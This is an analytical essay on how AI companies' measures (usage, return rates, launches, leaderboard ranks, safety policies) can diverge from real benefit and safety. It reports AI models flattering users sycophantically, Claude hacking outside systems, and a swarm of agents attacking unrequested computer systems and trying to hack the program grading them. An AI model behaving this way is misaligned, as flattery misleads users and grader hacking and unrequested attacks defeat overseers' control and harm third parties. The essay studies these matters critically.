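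Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more powerful ones with little human involvement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded the standards group Guidelight AI Standards, said that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler was reporting other people's opinions, and no survey shows how many researchers share them. The reasoning behind this view is that if the danger comes from whoever first builds AI that improves itself, the company most likely to get there first is the most dangerous, however careful it is.

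*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before trading began, accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. It also says the company uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed. Other signatories include the physicist Max Tegmark, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Nobel prize-winning economist Oliver Hart.

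Some of the statement is a matter of record. Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down unilaterally, though it published the new policy, so "quietly" seems unfair. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus presents AI that helps to build better AI as the core of the business plan, and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The statement also makes a claim about the motives behind the company's safety work, but offers no evidence for it. The signatories don't all want the same thing. They include Guillaume Verdon, better known for campaigning to speed technology up, and Igor Babuschkin, who runs an AI company and co-founded another, xAI.

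Calvin's criticism is more specific and so more useful. He listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was, including $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the weaker safety policy, and a draft bill it gave to Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. He also cited a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outside systems. The letter attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration, an explanation Anthropic later retreated from.

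In a long reply, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter and the draft bill better, defended the new safety policy as necessary flexibility, and called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business. He also gave his own list of the company's actions, which he said far outweighed those on Calvin's list. It included SB 53, the biological safeguards, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, the Pentagon dispute, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Anthropic's spokesperson told Fortune that the company remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

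The two lists are compatible, because most of Amodei's items are sacrifices Anthropic made while it continued to grow, and most of Calvin's are about the growth itself. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the company but often critical, thinks it can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires. To answer Calvin's list, Amodei's would need an example of Anthropic giving up, or at least risking, its position at the frontier. The delay of Mythos comes closest, but a company can delay one model and remain in the lead.

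Anthropic could make its last premise easier to test by saying in advance which findings would make it stop, regardless of what its rivals did or how much it owed for computing. It came close to doing this in its first safety policy.

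## Usage as a measure of benefit to users

Someone who uses a chatbot gets something from it now, whereas revenue can buy influence that a company might later use well. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and by the autumn of 2026 more than a billion people used ChatGPT every week.

Nobody has to use ChatGPT, and people usually know better than a researcher what they need. They may try a new product out of curiosity, but they tend to come back only if it helped. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong, who said the company looks at return visits as a sign that people find the chatbot "useful enough to come back to". A count of users also includes people whom revenue leaves out, since someone who can't afford a subscription counts as much as a banker.

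Most of what people ask for is practical. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information and writing made up 77% of use, while relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out within seconds whether it works, and if it doesn't, they will look elsewhere.

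Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her brother and asks a chatbot whether she should apologise. It tells her she did nothing wrong. She clicks the thumbs-up button and comes back the next day with another problem. A year later, she may wish the chatbot had told her to call him. Its answer has also left her brother worse off, though he has never used the chatbot.

A user's thumbs-up and return visit show what she chose in the moment, but not whether she would endorse that choice later or how it affected anyone else. When she wants help with a spreadsheet formula, all three usually agree, so usage is a fairly good measure of benefit. They can easily disagree when she wants advice about a quarrel, and a company that counts only ratings and visits can't tell when that happens.

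### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The longer of its two posts about what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also give a thumbs-up to answers that are merely pleasant, so the ratings correlate imperfectly with quality. This is an example of regressional Goodhart, and it was fairly harmless at this stage.

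The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check. This looks like extremal Goodhart. Users' approval had been a reasonable guide to quality under the old mix of signals, but the new mix made the model so agreeable that this was no longer true. In its shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

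Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had compared a handful of candidates this way and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

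The return rate is vulnerable to causal Goodhart. When people return to a chatbot mainly because it is useful, a higher return rate indicates a more useful chatbot. Flattery gives them another reason to return, so the rate can rise while usefulness stays the same or falls. OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its launch checks did not include a test for it, which could have distinguished flattery from usefulness.

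OpenAI writes that expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but that their hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. But the Times reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers despite the testers' unease, which it later called "the wrong call".

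That decision is closer to surrogation than to any of the four Goodhart mechanisms, none of which explains it. OpenAI treated users' approval as if it were benefit to users, even after people whose job was to notice the difference had raised doubts. But the decision was less foolish than it looks in hindsight, because a few experts had only vague doubts and the feedback from a much larger number of users was apparently favorable.

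OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. One user asked it, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update entirely, which took about a day.

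The withdrawal only partly solved the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Public complaints led to a correction within days, so one can read the episode as a defence of listening to users. But the A/B test was also user feedback, and it had favoured the change that people complained about. The complaints were more informative, probably because the people who complained had compared many answers and noticed a pattern, while a thumbs-up usually concerns one answer. However, complaints work best against blatant flattery. The March version was subtler, and hundreds of millions of people went on using it.

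### The return rate becomes a target

OpenAI's posts list "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in A/B tests but don't mention daily return rates. The Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, is the source for what is known about how much weight OpenAI gave those rates. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the paper that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. He said this was controversial at the time because researchers asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

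OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Wong said the company was building ChatGPT to help users "thrive and reach their goals". In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found the new model cold. In October, according to four employees, Turley told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

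In April, OpenAI had used the return rate to help choose between finished models, but the October goal gave staff a target of 5% more daily users by December. A team with that target has a reason to look for anything that brings people back, which creates a risk of adversarial Goodhart. This had played no obvious part in the GPT-4o episode, where nobody seems to have set out to make the model flatter users. There is no public evidence that any team pursued the October goal at users' expense.

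A 5% goal also doesn't measure what happens to the people at the extremes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of them had used it for many hours every day, so they would have counted as successes in a daily return rate. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and the estimate doesn't show how many got worse because of it. But even if ChatGPT had harmed all of them and they had all stopped using it, the loss of 0.07% of users would hardly have been noticeable next to a 5% rise.

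### How much flattery do people want?

Experiments since then have tested whether people prefer flattering answers and whether they are harmed by them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with human advisers. The models affirmed what people had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The study also tested the models on posts from an online forum where the community had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average.

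The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour. Those who got the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again. Across the experiments, people rated flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattery. Stanford University (2026) adds that participants rated both kinds of chatbot as equally objective, so they may not have noticed the flattery.

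The experiment measured the same pattern as in the example of the woman and her brother. People preferred the flattering chatbot, so it would have won an A/B test, even though its effect on the other person in the conflict was worse. But nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, and someone who did nothing wrong may not owe an apology. Cheng and colleagues also compared flattery only with disapproval, not with a neutral answer or with no chatbot.

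Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people without a chatbot, and their results are much more favorable to usage as a measure of benefit. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing, forecasting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet after using it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone, and accuracy improved slightly on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected people to move further apart.

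This is likely because even slanted advice contains information, and people partly discount the slant. It supports the view that a somewhat sycophantic chatbot can be better than none. It is less clear that people would discount the slant equally well when asking whether they have treated their brother badly.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot that flattered people more than models on the market do. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. If that is right, companies that follow users' preferences won't make their models ever more flattering. Tests of 102 other models found no trend towards more sycophancy.

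*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) suggests where users' preferences would lead. The researchers gave one model four sets of instructions and measured how often each version answered accurately when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. They then had about 400 people use the versions to discuss policy or improve an email.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | How users rated it |
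|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Less satisfying and less respectful than the others |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Higher than the accurate version |
| Told to agree and validate | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

A mildly flattering version was also rated about as highly as the default. A company that tuned this model for approval would therefore have no reason to choose the version that nearly always gives in, but it wouldn't choose the most accurate one either. It would give up about 22 points of accuracy under pressure to satisfy users. With roughly 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed modest differences between the default and the flattering versions. They also found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, so the lost accuracy may not matter for every task.

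On personal matters people seem to want more flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which. When asked which they wanted to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

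### What weeks of use do to people

A single conversation can't show whether people benefit from returning to a chatbot. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran the first large experiment on this, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

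People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. This is the study's best-known result, but it is only a correlation. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but let participants decide how long to talk, so someone whose month was going badly may have talked more because of it. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season might account for the slight fall in average loneliness over the four weeks.

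The randomised part of the study is less worrying, because it suggests that a design can raise usage without making people worse off. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% more than people who typed. When time spent was held constant, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, although this advantage disappeared among heavy users.

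In a November 2026 study, Zhao and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day, and blocked more than 30 assistants on their computers. The longer break reduced loneliness by a statistically significant 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the middle of the loneliness ranking to about the 46th percentile. Participants also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

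This confirms that chatbot use can make people lonelier, but it weakens the idea that heavy or emotional use is to blame. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and those who used it for longer each day gained no more from the break, though those who had had an account for longer did. Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the break, but by then 24% of the long-break group and 34% of the other group had stopped answering. Zhao and colleagues also only recruited people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which leaves out anyone who valued it more.

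*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) also bears directly on return rates. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday for four weeks to a chatbot whose internal activity had been adjusted to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with them. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Over the same weeks, people became sadder when conversations ended, and more so with the relationship-seeking versions. They also grew more interested in future AI companionship, though four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

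Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and here the two diverged. The rate at which users return measures wanting, so it could rise for months while users enjoyed the product less and got no healthier.

Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks and found that those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who talked to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. The company would have seen only that these users felt increasingly understood by the chatbot.

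Other studies found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a companion chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a semester-long university trial of a tool built to support well-being. The tool raised positive feelings by about a third of a standard deviation by the sixth week, and loneliness fell more among its users than in the control group. Together with the studies above, these results suggest that what a chatbot is designed to do matters more than how much people use it. The effects in all these studies are small, and an average effect close to zero can include great harm to a few people and great benefit to others.

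Asking users to rate a conversation later instead of at once would still miss some of the worst cases, because a person who has come to believe something false has no reason to regret the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Users gave more thumbs-up than usual to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. When there were signs that such a conversation had actually distorted someone's actions or value judgements, ratings were well below the usual level, as one would expect if people came to regret it. But when there were signs that it had distorted someone's picture of reality, ratings stayed above the usual level.

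### Advertising, subscriptions and payment per use

How much a company gains from extra usage depends on who pays for it. Altman once called advertising a last resort, but in January 2026 OpenAI announced ads for users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid versions. According to Fortune (2026), the company linked this to its mission, arguing that ads make AI "accessible to everyone" by keeping prices low. Serving free users does cost money, and an ad seems a small burden for someone who can't afford a subscription.

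OpenAI announced at the end of August that its ads had reached a run rate of $1 billion in under 200 days (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). That run rate was only about 2.5% of OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

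Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February as the company began testing ads, and explained her decision in the New York Times. She was concerned that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She didn't think ads were wrong in themselves, and she expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles, but she feared that a business built on ads would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules later. Her alternatives included using revenue from businesses to subsidise free access, and giving an independent body binding power over the use of conversation data.

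OpenAI's principles say that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers can't see users' conversations, and that the company doesn't sell users' data to advertisers. It labels ads and keeps them separate from the answers. The ads have since moved closer to the conversation without clearly breaking any of these rules. In September the company began testing "Sponsored Agents", which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. The promise about ChatGPT's answers presumably doesn't cover what a sponsored agent tells a customer. The change fits Hitzig's prediction, but any growing ad business would do the same.

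Suppose Tern, the invented AI company, spends 2 cents on computing for each message. It can charge $20 a month, show ads worth 3 cents a message, or charge 5 cents a message. Here is its monthly profit from one user:

| How Tern earns money | 200 messages | 400 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $16 | $12 |
| Ads | $2 | $4 |
| Payment per message | $6 | $12 |

If Tern can get the user to send twice as many messages, its profit doubles if it sells ads or charges per message, but falls by a quarter if it charges a subscription. A subscription business would like customers to solve their problems quickly and log off, but it also needs them to renew. If the extra messages raised the user's chance of renewing from, say, 60% to over 80%, its profit would rise overall. Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to keep people talking, but they reward anything that makes a chatbot hard to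 give up, including the attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured.

Payment per use ties revenue most directly to consumption, and it is common in sales to businesses, including Anthropic's. If a model writes twice as much code as a task needs, it also brings in twice the revenue, unless the customer notices. Businesses often notice, because they get a bill and can compare the cost of a finished task across suppliers. But the employee who runs up the bill usually doesn't pay it, as the leaderboards at Meta showed. Flattery is even harder to spot than waste because it doesn't show up on a bill.

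Advertising differs from the simple example because most campaigns now pay by the click or bid for results such as sales, according to OpenAI. The company can therefore earn much more from two minutes spent choosing a mattress than from an hour of complaining about one's boss. This tempts it more to steer conversations towards purchases than to prolong them, so the most important of its promises about ads is that they won't influence ChatGPT's answers.

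### What the companies promise and what outsiders could check

OpenAI has also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Reece, a software developer, doubted that this would last, because a company that makes money from ads finds it hard not to want more of them. Even if OpenAI keeps its word, it could still aim for 5% more daily users, because someone who visits for one minute a day counts in full towards that goal.

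OpenAI announced more substantial changes after the GPT-4o episode. It said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

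Anthropic had a test for sycophancy by 2022, three years before OpenAI made such a test part of its launch process. In February 2026 it promised to keep Claude free of ads, and its constitution says Claude should be engaging only in the way a caring friend is. These are good signs, but Anthropic's models were among the 11 that Cheng and colleagues tested, and a ban on ads doesn't remove the incentives that come with subscriptions and payment per use. Google would find it harder to make such a promise because most of its revenue comes from advertising.

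Outsiders can already check some of this without a company's help. Anyone with access to a model can test how often it sides with people who are in the wrong, and repeat the test after each update. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require such audits before release. Researchers can also run more experiments like the one by Zhao and colleagues, preferably for longer and with people who would have to be paid more than $40 a week to take part.

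Checking whether ads influence answers is harder. A researcher could ask the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts advertising and count how often ChatGPT recommends it. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so detecting a rise from 20% to 23% would take about 3,000 answers in each period. The researcher would also need to know when the campaign began and rule out other causes, such as good reviews or a change of model. Comparing users who see ads with users who don't would be easier, but it would miss any influence on the model itself, which both groups share.

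Promises about what a company optimizes for are the hardest to check, because the evidence is inside the company. Outsiders would need to see which measures decided past A/B tests, what goals product teams had, whether anyone's pay depended on meeting those goals, and how often testers' doubts stopped a launch. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but did not explain what those metrics were, which makes the result less informative.

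OpenAI is willing to allow outside evaluation for some purposes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes safeguards meant to keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable conversations, and pilots in which the measurement firms DoubleVerify and IAS evaluate whether ads appear in suitable places. The pilots exist to reassure advertisers, who don't want their brands shown beside conversations with people in distress. A similar arrangement could let independent researchers check, on users' behalf, whether those conversations went well.

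## Product launches as a measure of progress, and the safety checks before release

Most people can benefit from an AI model only after a company releases it, so a launch looks like a step towards benefiting humanity. OpenAI also argues that releasing models regularly makes AI safer. But a launch brings in revenue and users too. When a company has both mission-related and financial reasons to release a model, outsiders can't easily tell which determined the date.

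### Releasing models in order to learn from them

OpenAI releases a series of gradually stronger models instead of developing one very powerful system in private, an approach it calls iterative deployment. It was more hesitant in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It then released the model in stages over nine months. OpenAI has since described that caution as out of proportion to the model's apparent power.

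Altman argued for iterative deployment in a February 2023 essay on planning for AGI. He reasoned that gradual releases give the public, companies and lawmakers time to see what AI can do and adapt to it. They also expose flaws while the models are still weak enough that mistakes do little harm.

Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public holds 100 million conversations a day, the fault will appear about 100 times on the first day. No company could test that much before a launch, so OpenAI's argument is good for faults this rare.

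Fixing problems after release works as long as someone notices the harm, the company acts on it and the damage can be undone. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, came close to meeting these conditions, but the version that replaced it flattered users more subtly, and this mostly went unnoticed.

Some damage can't be undone. If the fault in the example is that the model explains how to make a dangerous pathogen, 100 people would get the explanation on the first day, and the company might first learn of the fault from an outbreak. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't recall them after it finds a flaw.

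It also takes time to learn what a model does to its users. The experiments on loneliness and dependence took weeks to run and longer to analyse. If that work takes six months, a company that launches a model every two months will have released three more by the time it is finished. Each launch also pressures rivals to respond, which leaves everyone less time to adapt. Altman acknowledged in 2023 that the risks of deployment, including an unsafe race, could come to outweigh the benefits, and said OpenAI would then change its plans.

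Iterative deployment also does nothing about harm that a model causes before its launch, and a safety check on launch day comes too late to prevent it. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes such an incident, named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and also tried to hack into the program that was grading their performance.

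### What a launch is worth

AI companies lose ground quickly when their newest models disappoint. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes largely to a period when its models compared poorly with others. Customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions data retention problems and a possible summer lull as factors.

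Suppose Tern, the invented AI company, takes in $5 billion a quarter, 80% of it from models less than six months old. Its rival Skua then releases a better model, and 25% of the customers using Tern's newest models switch. Tern loses $1 billion a quarter until it catches up, so each week of extra testing costs it about $77 million. Tern's managers know that figure far more precisely than they know what the testing might find.

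Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to very good reviews. The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI staff at the start of December. He told them to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red had mainly helped to focus resources.

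The memo shows how quickly one company's launch can change another company's priorities. It isn't evidence that OpenAI skipped any tests, and OpenAI even put off a source of revenue to improve the product.

Google had gone through the same thing three years earlier. It had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because it worried about false and offensive answers. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared its own code red, according to The New York Times, and in February 2023 the company announced a chatbot called Bard. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day.

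Investors can therefore punish a hasty launch as well as a late one. However, anyone could check the mistake about the telescope, while investors could not have seen whether a company had cut a test for biological risks from six weeks to one.

### Shorter tests and late reports

Journalists have documented several launches in which safety testing was short or the safety report came late. The Washington Post reported on GPT-4o, the Financial Times on OpenAI's o3, and TechCrunch on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's lapses come from its own review. These are the main cases, with the companies' replies:

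| Release | What happened | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, May 2024 | Staff had about a week for tests of catastrophic risks | It did not cut corners, though the launch was stressful for staff |
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2024 | One round finished three days after the three-month limit; some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance | The risk was minimal; it extended the limit to six months |
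| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google published the safety document about three weeks after people could use the model | The first version was experimental |
| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | Some testers had less than a week, compared with months for GPT-4 | Automation had made testing more efficient |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No separate safety report | It was not a frontier model, so it did not need one |
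| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI published the safety document in August | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

OpenAI's point about automation is reasonable, because a computer can run thousands of standard tests overnight. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Running familiar tests faster wouldn't help much in finding an ability that nobody had thought to test for.

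A late report is a different failing from a short test, since the company may have done the work on time, as Google said it had. But outsiders can't check the company's reasoning during the first weeks of use, when a warning would be most valuable. By the time the report appears, the press and customers have usually moved on to the next model.

We can't tell from these cases how common rushed testing is. Testers who had enough time have no reason to contact a newspaper, and a company whose staff never talk to reporters may be no more careful than one whose staff do. Anthropic's lapses were the smallest on the list, but they are the only ones that a company chose to describe in its own words.

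Anthropic has also adjusted a standard shortly before a launch. In May 2025 it was preparing to apply a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, to a new model for the first time. On 14 May it narrowed the standard's security requirements so they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May. Anthropic explains in the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the main danger was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect this. That is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change months earlier, when no launch depended on it.

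### How to win on launch day

For several years, a model's rank on Chatbot Arena was one of the most prominent scores in launch announcements. Visitors to the site ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings like those of chess players.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that some large companies could privately test many versions of a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before launching its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller AI company that competes on the same leaderboard.

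To see how much luck affects the ratings, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which ended up 17 points apart. If chance moves ratings by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 identical models will score about 20 points above its true level. This is regressional Goodhart, like the choice of Tern's top-earning project, except that here a company can decide how many models to submit. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's votes. Companies can train on this data to suit the voters' tastes.

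With Llama 4, Meta went beyond picking a lucky version and tuned an experimental model for conversation. That model reached second place on the ranking site LMArena in April 2025, but people could not download it. The version they could download came in at around 32nd when the site tested it. Meta said that it tries out many custom versions and had labelled this one as experimental. The site's operators replied that Meta had not followed their policy as intended, and they changed the rules.

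The operators disputed much of the study. They said every company was free to test in private, and that the advantage from picking the best of many versions was small and faded as new votes came in. Even if they are right, the score is most inflated on launch day, when most people read about it. An accurate score would still measure only which answers visitors like, and the experiments with flattering chatbots showed that this is a doubtful guide to what is good for them.

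### What is supposed to stop a launch

Frontier safety policies are the companies' main defence against releasing a dangerous model on schedule. If tests show that a model has reached or is close to a threshold for a dangerous ability, someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use biological or chemical weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic promises to keep filters that block dangerous answers, vet users who need exemptions, pay people to report ways around the filters, and protect the model's weights from theft.

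The three companies' policies differ mostly in how firm the requirements are:

| | OpenAI, April 2025 version | Google DeepMind, 2025 versions | Anthropic, July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | The same areas, plus harmful manipulation and models that resist control | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |
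| Required safeguards | Before release at the "High" level; during development too at "Critical" | A written safety case before release | The company's own planned protections, plus a published risk report |
| Who decides | Executives, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | A governance body inside the company | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

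In each case, the first decision belongs to people whose employer loses money if the launch is late. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous.

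The thresholds are also hard to measure. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It has since revised that threshold twice. In the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the rate of progress. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement, or two years' progress in one.

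The July revision excluded cases in which AI tools greatly speed up research but something else slows it down, so that overall progress stays level. This change may be sensible, since the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it also made the threshold harder to reach.

Soon afterwards, in an amendment to its prospectus filed on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold anyway, on the basis of "what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that the two judgements can both be true, because only the earlier one is about a single model, while the declaration is about a trend. The company made the announcement nine days before its shares began trading,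 so it can't have been avoiding awkward disclosures altogether.

### If a rival goes ahead

A threshold can stop a launch only if the company is willing to wait while others don't. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the commitment covered release as well as development. A footnote in the 2024 version already contained an escape clause. If a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, as long as it admitted how high the overall risk was and pressed the US government to act.

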